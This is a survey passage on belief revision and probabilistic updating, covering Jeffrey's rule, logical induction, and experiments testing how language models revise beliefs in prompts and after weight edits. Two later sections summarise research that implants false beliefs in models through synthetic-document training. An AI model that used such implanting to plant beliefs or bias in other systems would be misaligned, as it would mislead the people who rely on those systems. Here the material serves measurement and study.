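Sometimes an agent can't state what it has learned as a sentence that is certainly true. A technician who hears a faint noise may only be able to say that a disk fault now seems 80% likely. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases. The agent divides the possibilities into mutually exclusive cases E₁, E₂ and so on, gives them new probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on, and leaves the probabilities within each case as they were. Gyenis, in *Bayes rules all*, states the rule as

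P₂(H) = Σ qᵢ · P₁(H | Eᵢ)

If the new probabilities add up to 1, the result is coherent. Ordinary conditioning is the special case in which one of them equals 1. But the order of the inputs now matters. If one experience sets the probability of a disk fault to 0.8 and the next sets it to 0.3, the agent ends at 0.3, but in the opposite order it ends at 0.8. This is a graded form of the success postulate, since the latest input sets the probability regardless of earlier inputs.

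In 1978, Hartry Field reformulated the rule so that its input describes the change in belief rather than the resulting belief. Building on this, Wagner argues in *Probability Kinematics and Commutativity* (2002) that two agents learn the same thing when their odds change by the same factor, not when they arrive at the same probability. Wagner calls this factor, the new odds divided by the old, a Bayes factor.

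Moving from 0.5 to 0.8 multiplies an agent's odds by 4, and moving from 0.5 to 0.3 multiplies them by 3/7. Applying both factors, in either order, gives odds of 12/7, or a probability of about 0.63. The method also works when one input is about the disk and another is about the network, because each input multiplies the weight of each possible world by a fixed number.

Ratios of probabilities would not work as well as ratios of odds, because an input that doubles a probability of 0.4 cannot also double one of 0.8. Wagner (2022), in *Postscript to Richard Jeffrey's "Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability"*, found a subtle mistake in Jeffrey's account of when such ratios guarantee order-independence.

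The source of a number determines whether the agent should treat it as a final probability or as a multiplier. If a second technician has already taken the first one's opinion into account, the agent should adopt the second figure as it stands, and the order of the reports should matter. If the two worked separately, the agent should combine their evidence by multiplication. Gyenis also interprets Jeffrey's rule as a way to handle evidence that is certain but unspecified. For example, the technician heard a definite noise, even if the agent's language has no sentence for it.

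### From probabilities back to beliefs

An agent that assigns probabilities may still need all-or-nothing beliefs, for example to write a diagnosis in a log. If it believes whatever is probable enough, it runs into the lottery paradox. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, an agent with a threshold of 99% believes of each ticket that it will lose, and also that one will win. These beliefs are inconsistent even though the agent's probabilities are coherent.

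Lin and Kelly (2012), in *Propositional Reasoning that Tracks Probabilistic Reasoning*, add the requirement that belief revision track conditioning. Revising an agent's beliefs by new evidence must always give the same result as conditioning its probabilities on that evidence and then turning them into beliefs. Lin and Kelly prove that AGM revision cannot meet this requirement with any sensible rule for turning probabilities into beliefs.

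The server is enough to show the conflict in a simple case. Let "network only" have a probability of 0.55, "disk only" 0.30 and "both" 0.15. Suppose that when only two worlds remain, the agent believes the likelier one if it is at least three times as probable as the other, and otherwise has no opinion. Under the AGM postulates, the agent simply adds any report that is compatible with its beliefs, so no starting belief set is acceptable:

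- **The agent must rule out "both".** If it heard that there is a network fault, "network only" would be 3.7 times as probable as "both", so it would have to believe "network only". Under the AGM postulates, it could do so only if it had already ruled out "both".
- **It must also rule out "disk only".** Otherwise, a report of a disk fault would make it believe "disk only", which is only twice as probable as "both".
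- **It cannot believe "network only" either.** A report that there is only one fault would leave this belief in place, although "network only" is just 1.8 times as probable as "disk only".

Similar numbers cause the same problem for any threshold above one. An agent can avoid it by always believing the most probable world, since its probabilities then work like a plausibility order. But it would then have to believe a world with a probability of 0.34 even when two others have 0.33 each.

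Lin and Kelly prefer to change the revision rule. They combine Isaac Levi's rule, which compares the odds between possibilities, with a form of revision by Yoav Shoham that violates the AGM postulates. With a threshold of three, the server agent first rules out "both", because "network only" is 3.7 times as probable. After a report of a disk fault, it considers "both" possible again, even though the report did not contradict anything it believed. This seems reasonable, since "both" had looked unlikely only compared with "network only", which the report has eliminated. *Belief Revision from Probability* (2023) develops a rival account whose principles are also much weaker than AGM's.

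### Logical induction for agents with limited computation

Coherence requires an agent to give every logical truth a probability of one, including theorems nobody has proved. No computer can meet this standard for arithmetic. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) describes an algorithm that gives probabilities to all the sentences of a formal language and improves them day by day, while a separate program gradually proves theorems.

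*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explains a standard for good probabilities based on trading. A share in each sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The agent's probability is the price, so at 50% anyone can buy or sell the share for 50 cents. A trader is any reasonably fast program that places orders in response to the prices. The agent is a logical inductor if no trader can make unlimited profits while keeping its possible losses within a fixed limit.

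Some sentences can be neither proved nor disproved, so their shares never pay out. The criterion therefore values a trader's shares under every assignment of true and false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and fits the theorems proved so far. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) notes that this lets unprovable sentences have probabilities above zero, where a market in provability alone would not.

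The algorithm for building such an agent goes through a list of all possible traders, gives each a limited budget, and pools their orders. Each day it looks for prices at which the pool can gain almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true. These prices exist because each trader's orders must change smoothly as prices change. If the pool would buy at a low price and sell at a high one, there must be a price in between at which it would do neither. The algorithm allows the pool to gain at most $0.50 on the first day, $0.25 on the second, and so on, for a total of at most $1. A trader with unlimited profits would make the pool's profits unlimited too, so no such trader can exist.

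The probabilities must therefore converge. If the price of a sentence kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could buy one share at each low and sell it at each high. It would make at least 20 cents per cycle and never have more than one share at risk.

A similar argument shows that the limits are coherent. Suppose the price of a sentence stayed at 50 cents and the price of its negation at 40. Every day, a trader could buy both for 90 cents and hold a pair worth exactly $1 in every permitted assignment. In the limit, provable sentences have probability one and disprovable sentences have probability zero.

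A logical inductor can also recognise patterns in statements before it has time to calculate whether they are true. If no fast program can predict the digits of π, the inductor's probability that a distant digit is 7 approaches 10% long before it could compute that digit.

But the criterion guarantees nothing about prices on any particular day. It rules out only unlimited profits, so an agent could replace its first million days of prices with arbitrary numbers and still be a logical inductor. A designer also cannot calculate, in general, how long to wait for prices to approach their limits. Suppose a program could name, for every sentence of arithmetic, a day from which the sentence's price stays within 10 cents of its limit. Checking the prices on those days would then separate all the provable sentences from all the disprovable ones, which logicians have proved no program can do.

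## Experiments on language models revising beliefs in a prompt

Researchers test a language model's behaviour because it has no explicit plausibility order or table of probabilities to check against a theorem's assumptions. They put premises in the prompt to stand in for the agent's old beliefs, add a new statement, and ask what the model now accepts.

### How a postulate becomes a test

The table gives one item for success, one for minimal change and one for Darwiche and Pearl's C2.

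| Property | Premises | New statement | Question | Required answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | The parcel is in the office. The lift is working. | The parcel is not in the office. | Is the parcel in the office? | No |
| Minimal change | The parcel is in the office. The lift is working. | The canteen is closed. | Is the parcel in the office? Is the lift working? Is the car park full? | Yes, yes, cannot tell |
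| C2 | The parcel is in the office or the warehouse. | The parcel is in the office. Then, in a later message: the parcel is not in the office. | Where is the parcel? | In the warehouse |

In the minimal-change item, the news about the canteen contradicts nothing, so Vacuity requires the model to keep both premises, and Inclusion forbids it from concluding anything about the car park. In the C2 item, the later message contradicts the earlier one, so the model must answer as if it had received only the later one. A tester can check this without an answer key by giving the model only the later message in a fresh conversation and comparing the answers.

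It is harder to write a fair item about what a model should keep after a contradiction. In the success item, most people would expect the model to still believe the lift is working. None of the eight AGM postulates requires this, since amnesic revision satisfies them all and drops every old belief. A benchmark that tests for it has to add its own requirement.

### The AGM-Bench results

*AGM-Bench* (2026) tests seven language models, including the reasoning-trained models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, on 2,400 artificial scenarios of controlled logical complexity. The scenarios cover Success, Consistency, Inclusion, Vacuity, Extensionality, the Darwiche–Pearl postulates, and a requirement that beliefs unrelated to the new statement stay the same. *AGM-Bench* calls this last requirement Preservation, a name that refers to a different requirement in Gärdenfors's theorem.

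All seven models satisfied Success and Consistency at high rates, but they systematically violated Inclusion and changed unrelated beliefs. Under repeated revision, they often kept claims that the prompt had withdrawn and gave up beliefs that the new evidence did not affect. The reasoning-trained models were better at single revisions, but their scores fell faster than those of ordinary chat models over repeated revisions. This doesn't necessarily mean that they ended up worse, because they started with higher scores. Newer models have replaced o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1.

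The violations show that these models are not guaranteed to satisfy Inclusion, and the high rates for Success and Consistency don't prove that the models always satisfy those either. Even if a model passed 2,400 independent tests without an error, its true failure rate could be as high as about 1 in 800, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an agent would have a 71% chance of at least one failure in 1,000 revisions.

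The results on unrelated beliefs are harder to interpret. Peppas and colleagues proved that if "unrelated" means sharing no vocabulary, no revision rule can satisfy the AGM postulates and C1 to C4 and also protect unrelated beliefs in every case. Under that definition, a low score refutes a guarantee only if the scenarios avoid cases like the second engineer's circuit, where changing the "unrelated" belief was sensible.

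### Withdrawing a reason but not the conclusion

A message can also withdraw an earlier statement without denying it. This is contraction, not revision, and the model has to work out which conclusions still have support. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) uses a simple selection task. The prompt tells the model to choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody does, the one with the highest score. Candidates A, B and C score 7, 9 and 5, and B has priority, so the model should choose B. The next message withdraws B's priority, but B is still the right choice because B also has the highest score. In other versions, another candidate has the highest score, so the answer should change.

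Park and colleagues tested ten open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on this task and three others. The models answered either directly or after reasoning briefly in writing. The table shows average accuracy in per cent.

| Task | Before the withdrawal | Answer should stay: direct | Answer should stay: with reasoning | Answer should change: direct | Answer should change: with reasoning |
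|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a candidate | 100.0 | 46.7 | 74.5 | 93.1 | 91.8 |
| Tracking events over time (bAbI) | 76.1 | 64.5 | 79.8 | 56.4 | 80.1 |
| Logical inference (FOLIO) | 63.1 | 30.9 | 53.5 | 81.3 | 80.9 |
| Logical inference (ProofWriter) | 52.7 | 28.6 | 41.2 | 42.3 | 58.4 |

The candidate task gives the clearest evidence, because the models had answered it correctly before the withdrawal. When one reason for a conclusion was withdrawn, they often dropped the conclusion too, even though it was still correct. In some written reasoning, a model excluded the candidate who had lost priority and compared only the other two. On the logic tasks, the models were often wrong from the start, so a low score there can reflect poor logic as well as poor revision.

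Park and colleagues told five of the models to review the remaining evidence, which raised accuracy by only 3.2 percentage points on average when the answer should not change. Fine-tuning on a task helped much more with that task, but the gains on other tasks were modest and varied between models.

A test in which the answer always has to change would have missed the problem, because a model that abandons its answer after every withdrawal would do well on it. Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2024) found a similar trade-off in about 30 earlier language models. The models that were good at revising their conclusions often did worse when no revision was needed.

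### Does the order of the evidence matter?

Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, measured how the order of real biological evidence affects a model's probability estimates. A typical hypothesis is that a certain drug makes a certain gene more active in a line of cancer cells. The model reads summaries of related experiments and states the probability that a direct test would support the hypothesis.

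To isolate the effect of order, Igoe and colleagues placed one strong supporting result at position 1, 4, 7 or 10 among nine neutral results, whose order stayed fixed. They did this for 256 hypotheses in each of three fields. They compared the model's stated probability when the strong result came first with its average at the three later positions. Differences are in decibans, and each deciban multiplies the odds by about 1.26. The last column shows how the average difference would change a probability of 50%.

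| Model | Average difference when the strong result comes first | 95% interval | 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibis0 (classifier) | +1.01 | +0.82 to +1.22 | 55.8% |
| Qwen3 without reasoning | +0.69 | +0.21 to +1.18 | 54.0% |
| Qwen3 with reasoning | +0.20 | +0.11 to +0.30 | 51.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | −0.03 | −0.29 to +0.23 | 49.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.27 | −0.37 to −0.18 | 48.4% |

The effects are small, but any reliable difference refutes exact order-independence, so the results rule out that guarantee for every model in the table except GPT-5.6-sol. Forecasting accurately doesn't prevent order effects either. The Ibis0 classifier, which Igoe and colleagues trained on this kind of question, made the most accurate forecasts but had the largest order effect.

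The average for GPT-5.6-sol is close to zero, but order may still affect its answers, because effects in opposite directions cancel out in an average. The width of the interval implies that the differences for individual hypotheses had a standard deviation of about 3.7 decibans, which is enough to move a probability from 50% to 70%. Random variation between runs may account for part of this variation.

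Igoe and colleagues also showed each model a supporting result, a constructed result of equal size in the opposite direction, and then the two together. They compared the effect of the pair with the sum of the separate effects. The average discrepancy was 0.26 decibans for GPT-5.6-sol, 1.55 for Claude Opus 5 and 7.54 for Qwen3 without reasoning. Such a discrepancy is weaker evidence of incoherence than an order effect, because a Bayesian agent should add the two effects only if the results are independent once it knows whether the hypothesis is true.

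Order can matter more when the evidence contradicts itself. *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares prompts that put the correct evidence before the conflicting evidence with prompts that put it after. The effect varied widely between models and types of conflict. Two of the most easily misled models, Qwen3-8B and Open-Mistral-7B, could do notably better when the correct evidence came first. Reasoning models were generally less sensitive to order, and o3-mini was the most stable.

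In *Elicitation Matters* (2026), language models predicted the numerical values of an unknown function from a few observations. Presenting the same observations in a different order could change a model's final predictions. A Gaussian process, a standard statistical method for this task, ended in the same state regardless of the order.

A designer can remove the effect of arrival order without changing the model. The agent stores every report, sorts them by a fixed rule such as alphabetical order, and puts the sorted list into a new prompt whenever it needs an answer. If the model's output is deterministic, the same reports then always produce the same answer. The answer may still depend on the sorting rule, and the method works only while all the reports fit in the prompt.

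### Do stated probabilities drift predictably?

The martingale property requires an agent's current probability to equal the average of the probabilities it expects to hold later. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested whether language models satisfy it. They point out that even a small chance of error at each step would trivially violate the exact property, so they used short sequences and looked for violations too large to be approximation errors.

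He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, looked for drift while a model reasons. They tested six models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek's R1 and V3, and the Scout and Maverick versions of Llama 4) on three kinds of question: forecasts of real events, contested opinions from the online forum r/ChangeMyView, and whether a conference would accept a research paper. Each combination of model, prompt and method covered more than 100 questions. GPT-4o acted as a judge, reading the reasoning and assigning a probability to the view expressed at each step. He and colleagues then fitted the line

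change in probability = M × current probability + constant

M is zero when the current probability does not help predict the change. When M is positive, high probabilities tend to rise relative to low ones, so the model moves further toward its initial view.

M was positive in 51 of the 54 settings where a single model reasoned step by step. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for contested opinions. With an M of 0.103, the gap between a probability of 20% and one of 80% grows by about six percentage points per reasoning step. When two copies of a model debated each other, M was not statistically significant in any of the 18 forecasting settings.

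The judge is a possible source of error. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) warns that noisy estimates of belief bias this kind of score. Purely random noise can't explain the positive values, though. It would push M down, because a probability that the judge overestimates at one step will usually seem to fall at the next. A systematic error could explain them, for example if the judge rates the same opinion as firmer at the end of a long argument. GPT-4o's ratings correlated at 0.72 to 0.88 with those of two people and three other models, but those people and models might make the same error.

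The martingale theorem also concerns an agent's own expectations. In the fair-coin example, a coherent agent's probabilities drifted on average because none of its hypotheses was true. That explains less of the drift here, because He and colleagues studied models that were reasoning without searching for new evidence. Greater drift was also associated with less accurate forecasts, so the extra confidence was probably unjustified.

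*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) needs no judge because it uses the probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers to multiple-choice questions. It finds a marked drift early in the sequence. An additional training objective greatly reduced the drift on all the datasets and models tested. A smaller average violation does not guarantee that the property holds on the next question.

Language models given new evidence usually err by changing their beliefs too much. Igoe and colleagues found that every model they tested overreacted to experimental results on average, although the effect was too small to be certain for one of the models they had trained. Qwen3 without reasoning made changes about eight times larger than the outcomes justified. This shows poor calibration rather than incoherence, because an agent can follow Bayes' rule exactly and still misjudge how informative an experiment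 is.

Models do much better when the prompt states all the relevant probabilities and they can reason before answering. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, invented families of proteins and asked models to identify a protein from up to six experiments. The prompt gave the starting probabilities and the chance of every result, so the correct answer followed from Bayes' rule. Over 40 runs per model, models that answered immediately gave badly wrong answers after a few experiments. With reasoning switched on, three open-weight models from 2026 came close to the exact probabilities.

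In a harder version, the calculation had no exact formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for a simulation but could not run one, and it sometimes made up the results. When Filbry and colleagues gave it access to Python, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the correct probabilities. An agent that passes the calculation to a program can rely on a proof about that program, as long as the model describes the problem to it correctly. This is difficult because real evidence rarely comes with stated probabilities.

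### Do the answers reveal beliefs?

All these experiments test only what a model writes in reply to a particular question, which may not be what it believes. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) developed measures of how deeply a model believes a fact that researchers have tried to implant. By these measures, putting the fact in a prompt did not produce a genuine belief, while training the model on synthetic documents often did. A model that passes a test of success may therefore be answering as if the new statement were true without believing it.

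Wording can also affect the results. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates how much one belief depends on another by asking about sentences of the form "x and P". Reversing the order to "P and x", which means the same thing, changed the estimates, and the size of the change varied greatly between models. According to the paper, this may be due to the way of asking rather than a belief that depends on order.

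A language model's answers in separate conversations may be inconsistent with one another. Filbry and colleagues asked models for the probabilities of logically related future events in 30 scenarios and looked for Dutch books, sets of bets that seem fair by the model's own probabilities but together guarantee a loss. For example, a model that gives probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 to two events that cannot both happen would pay $1.10 for two bets that together return at most $1. When each question had its own conversation, almost every combination of model and type of error had Dutch books in more than half the scenarios. When all the questions were in one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and only one scenario allowed a Dutch book for Gemma 4 31B.

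Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tested whether a model's stated probabilities explain its decisions. They gave models descriptions of patients in four medical settings and asked for the probability of a diagnosis in one conversation and a decision in another. If the stated probability included everything the model had worked out about the patient, the model's decision should give no further clue to the true diagnosis. The decisions did give further clues, so the stated probabilities were incomplete, but the discrepancy was small for the strongest models. Because a model that gave random probabilities and made random decisions would also pass this test, the researchers also checked whether the decisions changed systematically with the stated probabilities.

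Philosophers disagree about whether it makes sense to call a language model irrational. Hofweber, Hase and colleagues (2024) argue in *Are language models rational?* that coherence norms apply to some language models but not to others.

The usual reply to the objection is that when an agent contradicts itself or acts on a withdrawn claim, the user suffers the consequences whether or not the agent has beliefs. This reply is convincing when a model fails a test but less so when it passes, because users depend on the agent's behaviour in every conversation, not only the kind that researchers tested. Gemma 4 31B was almost perfectly coherent within one conversation, but it could still give contradictory probabilities in different ones. Filbry and colleagues recommend that agents keep an explicit record of their probabilities across conversations.

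## Experiments on editing a model's weights

Editing a model's weights should make a new fact available in every later conversation, whereas a fact given in a prompt is available only in that conversation. Retraining a large model for every new fact would be far too expensive, so researchers have developed methods that change only a small part of the weights. Many of these methods follow an explicit formula, so one can prove what an edit does to the numbers in a model, but only experiments can show how the model will then answer.

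### A layer as a table of keys and values

Locate-and-edit methods find the layers that contribute most to a fact, then rewrite part of them. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats part of each layer as a lookup table. One matrix turns the text so far into a list of numbers called a key, k. Another matrix, W, multiplies the key to give a second list, the value v = Wk, which later layers use to choose the next word.

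Suppose an editor wants a model to complete "The president of the United States is" with a new name. The method takes three steps:

1. It runs the prompt and records the key at the last word of the subject, here "States".
2. It searches for a value, v<sub>new</sub>, that would make the model give the new name if the layer produced it.
3. It changes W so that k produces v<sub>new</sub>, while disturbing the values for other keys as little as possible.

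Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, give the basic formula for the last step:

W′ = W + (v<sub>new</sub> − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The matrix C is the average of kkᵀ over ordinary text, so it records which keys are common. Of all the changes that make k produce exactly v<sub>new</sub>, this one has the smallest average squared effect on the values for ordinary keys.

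The best-known methods are ROME (2022), MEMIT (2023) and AlphaEdit (2025). Liu, Liu and colleagues show that all three minimise versions of the same quantity:

λ₁ · (squared error on the new facts) + λ₂ · (squared error on the old contents)

As λ₁ grows without limit, the edit must store the new facts exactly, as in ROME. MEMIT instead balances storing new facts against preserving old ones, and can write thousands of facts at once. As λ₂ grows without limit, the edit can change the weights only in directions that the old keys do not use, as in AlphaEdit. Many recent methods also protect the keys of earlier edits.

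### What the usual tests measure

Researchers usually score an edited model in four ways, which correspond roughly to requirements from belief revision. In the examples, an editor has changed the model's answer about who heads a company.

| Test | Example | Nearest requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Edit success | "Who runs the company?" gets the new name | Success |
| Generality | A reworded question gets the same answer | Extensionality |
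| Locality | The answer about another company stays the same | Minimal change |
| Portability | "Where was the company's head born?" gets the new person's birthplace | Closure |

Locality, like the prompt tests of unrelated beliefs, requires more than the AGM postulates do. A portability question tests closure only if the model already knows the other facts needed to answer it, such as the new person's birthplace.

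### Two edits to a very small layer

A layer with two weights and one output is enough to show how edits interfere. If C is the identity matrix, the formula becomes

w′ = w + (target − w · k) k / |k|²

where w · k is the layer's output for key k. The weights start at (0, 0). Edit A sets the output for key (1, 0) to 1, and edit B sets the output for key (0.6, 0.8) to 0.

| Order | Weights after one edit | Weights after both | A's output (target 1) | B's output (target 0) |
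|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | (1, 0) | (0.64, −0.48) | 0.64 | 0 |
| B, then A | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.6 |

The latest edit is always exact, so the rule satisfies success. But the rule damages the earlier edit because the two keys overlap, with a dot product of 0.6. If the keys were at right angles, neither edit would affect the other. Yet the edits are compatible, since the weights (1, −0.75) give both outputs exactly. Natural revision likewise lost one of two compatible server reports.

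Repeating the edits solves the problem. If the editor keeps applying A and then B, A's error after each round is 0.36, 0.13, 0.047 and so on, and the weights approach (1, −0.75). Each round multiplies the error by 0.36, the square of the overlap. With an overlap of 0.95, the factor would be about 0.90, and reducing the error to 1% would take about 45 rounds.

Repeating the edits doesn't help if two of them give different targets for the same key. If one edit sets the output for (1, 0) to 1 and another sets it to 0, the output alternates forever. A similar conflict can occur in real models even when the facts are compatible, because the key comes from the last word of the subject. Two facts about the same person can have nearly the same key but need different values. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025) found that the first edit in a sequence scored much lower when the last edit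 was about the same subject than when it was about a different one.

Protecting earlier keys exactly also solves the two-edit problem. After edit A, the editor may change only the second weight, because any other change would alter A's output. Edit B then gives (1, −0.75), and so does the opposite order. But neither weight could then change for a third edit, because keys with two numbers allow only two independent directions. Keys in Llama 3 8B have 14,336 numbers, so one layer cannot in general hold more than 14,336 edits exactly, and fewer if it must also keep its old contents.

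### Weight editing as belief revision

Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, gave the first full account of weight editing as belief revision. Earlier papers had argued that edited models should stay logically consistent, but a fact and its replacement rarely determine what else the model should believe. Hase and colleagues list 12 open problems, several of which belief revision theory had already met:

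- **Many possible worlds.** If a model learns that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots, both might be American, both Canadian, or both something else.
- **Background beliefs.** The right conclusion depends on what the model already believes, which testers had not checked before judging its answers.
- **Missing context.** An edit such as "The Space Needle is in London" arrives without a source or any evidence, so there is nothing to indicate how much weight it deserves.
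- **Complete corrigibility.** Developers may want a model to accept any edit from a trusted source, but nobody can work out everything that would follow if the moon were made of cheese.

Other problems are specific to language models. A model can express confidence through the probability it gives to an answer or through words such as "I am 80% sure", and an edit may change one without the other. It is also unclear why a few steps of training on one sentence should lead to a rational revision, since models learn to predict text from fixed data, which does not require them to revise anything. This last problem seems the most serious obstacle to a guarantee, because a method can minimise its objective perfectly without anything resembling inference.

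To test edits against correct answers, Hase and colleagues used Wikidata, a public database of facts, to build an artificial world in which some facts make others more likely. For example, where a person was educated affects their probable occupation. They generated a corpus of 204 million tokens and trained a small language model with 83 million parameters on it from scratch. The model memorised more than 90% of the 100,000 basic facts.

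A Bayesian model of the same data supplied the correct probabilities. It treats each sentence as one observation. It calculates the probability of an occupation as a weighted average over the possible schools, the same kind of average that Jeffrey's rule uses.

Suppose 60% of one school's graduates become architects, compared with 5% of people from other schools. If an edit raises the model's probability that someone attended this school from 2% to 95%, its probability that they are an architect should rise from about 6% to 57%.

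Hase and colleagues made 5,000 separate edits using LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the weights and performs about as well as ROME. The table shows how often, in per cent, the language model's answer agreed with the Bayesian model's. The last two columns cover only edits that should have changed the answer about a related fact.

| Question | All edits: before | All edits: after | Related answer should change: before | Related answer should change: after |
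|---|---|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 96 | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| A related fact about the same subject | 93 | 76 | 97 | 1 |
| The same kind of fact about another subject | 92 | 91 | 91 | 90 |

These edits were almost perfect on the usual tests of success and locality. But when an edit should have changed a related answer, the model gave the right one only 1% of the time. The average over all edits was much higher, at 76%, because many edits required no change in the related fact.

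The model's beliefs were also incoherent even before editing. The probabilities of a sentence and its negation should add up to one, but they were off by an average of 0.22 before editing and 0.23 afterwards. The experiment therefore cannot separate the weaknesses of the editing method from those of a small model that had memorised words such as "not" without learning what they mean. Hase and colleagues accept that a larger model might do better.

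### Which old beliefs should an edit keep?

*EVEDIT* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) examines one of these problems more closely. Suppose someone edits a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Tokyo. The model already believes that the tower is in France and that Tokyo is in Japan. The edit is compatible with either belief but not with both. The model could keep its belief about Tokyo and conclude that the tower is in Japan, or keep its belief about the tower and conclude that Tokyo is in France.

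Liu, Yu and colleagues call the old beliefs that must stay true throughout an edit the "deduction anchor". They prove that two common assumptions about the anchor lead to contradictions when an edit conflicts with some old beliefs but not all of them. If the anchor is empty, nothing identifies the indirect conflicts, so the model keeps both beliefs about France and Japan. If the anchor contains everything that does not directly contradict the edit, it contains both beliefs too. In classical logic, the model would then have to believe everything.

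A plausibility order would rank the world where the tower is in Tokyo above the world where Tokyo is in France. An edit alone does not include such a ranking, and the editing formula does not derive one from the model.

Liu, Yu and colleagues expected contradictory edits to make language models less certain rather than make them believe everything. They told models that a city was near another city in a different country, then asked which country the first city was in. The models became less certain of their answers, and the drop seemed larger for models that reason better. When the prompt described an event that explained the edit, the models became more certain about related questions. The edits were made in the prompt, so these tests do not directly show what happens when an edit changes the weights.

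Liu, Yu and colleagues had LLaMA2-7B-chat write questions and answers about each event, including "I don't know" when the event did not settle the question. Fine-tuning the model on these made its answers more than 55% more consistent with the edits than existing methods did. However, a description of an event only implies the anchor, and it may still leave important questions open.

### Implied facts in newer experiments

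Later work has confirmed that locate-and-edit methods are particularly weak on implied facts. *SUIT* (2025) reports results for 100 single edits about well-known subjects. On questions that followed logically from an edit, MEMIT scored 18.8%, AlphaEdit 21.0%, and SUIT, a newer method, 25.7%. On one of two tests that required combining an edit with another fact, all three methods scored zero.

*Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues, 2026) reports much more success from training models to use new facts. The researchers give a model a short story that explains each new fact, and have it write and answer questions that require combining the fact with its existing knowledge. A copy of the model is then trained to give the same answers, usually without seeing the story. The table shows Qwen3-32B's accuracy in per cent on realistic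 changes, such as a new company head. The first three columns of results are for immediate answers.

| Method | Edited fact, reworded | Implied facts | Facts implied by two or three edits together | The same, with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2 | 4.3 | 15.6 | 20.8 |
| Training on direct questions | 98.2 | 88.7 | 62.5 | 84.4 |
| Training on multi-step questions | 99.4 | 93.8 | 71.9 | 99.0 |

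AlphaEdit's edits often failed even on the original question if the model reasoned first. Its success rate fell from 96.5% to 17.5%.

Implausible edits were harder for the new method too. On a set of false facts, accuracy on implied facts fell from 89.0% to 43.6% when the model reasoned before answering. In one case, the model recalled the new fact, called it fictional, and returned to its old belief. Training on written reasoning as well as answers raised that accuracy to 83.0%. Gao and colleagues also found that stories worked better than bare facts, which supports the argument in *EVEDIT* that edits need context. They leave edits that conflict with one another as an open problem.

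Slocum and colleagues compared AlphaEdit with training on synthetic documents, using 24 false facts and Llama 3.3 70B. AlphaEdit could implant one aspect of a fact but did not produce a coherent belief. Training on 40,000 synthetic documents per fact, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages, often led the model to apply the fact in distantly related tasks. One test was whether a model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F would apply this when writing code for a smart oven.

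Even this training did not guarantee consistency. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but could identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text.

Another approach is to edit the implied facts along with the original one. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) does this on LLaMA3-8B and improves the score on 200 multi-step questions by 9.4% relative to the best earlier method. The advantage is larger for longer chains of reasoning. But someone must first identify the related facts, and listing every consequence of an edit is much of the problem.

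### Thousands of edits in a row

An agent that keeps learning needs many edits, and early locate-and-edit methods can break down after a few hundred. Liu, Zhu and colleagues applied all the edits in two standard datasets one at a time, 20,877 from CounterFact and 19,086 from ZsRE. The table shows some of the final scores for Llama 3 8B, in per cent. On CounterFact, an edit counts as a success if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one, so a score near 50 is no better than chance.

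| Method | CounterFact: edit success | CounterFact: locality | ZsRE: edit success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 7.2 | 89.8 | 36.1 |
| MEMIT | 51.0 | 49.1 | 1.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 66.3 | 50.0 | 22.3 |
| RLEdit | 65.4 | 47.9 | 81.6 |
| Norm anchoring | 98.0 | 60.4 | 93.2 |

Liu, Zhu and colleagues' own method, norm anchoring, kept nearly all the edits, but locality still fell by almost 30 points on CounterFact. The results also depended on the model. AlphaEdit broke down on Llama, but on Qwen2.5-7B it kept 84.6% of the CounterFact edits and 97.3% of the ZsRE edits.

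The breakdown comes from a feedback loop. With C as the identity matrix, each edit changes the squared size of the weights as follows:

‖W′‖² = ‖W‖² + (‖v<sub>new</sub>‖² − ‖v<sub>old</sub>‖²) / ‖k‖²

In the two-weight layer, edit A raises the squared size from 0 to 1, and edit B then lowers it to 0.64. In real models, the new values were larger on average than the ones they replaced, and the difference increased as the weights grew, so the growth was roughly exponential.

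Norm anchoring rescales each new value to a typical length measured on the unedited model. Liu, Zhu and colleagues conclude that this keeps the size of the weights bounded. Their analysis relies on relationships they measured in particular models, so the bound is a well-supported prediction and not a guarantee for every model.

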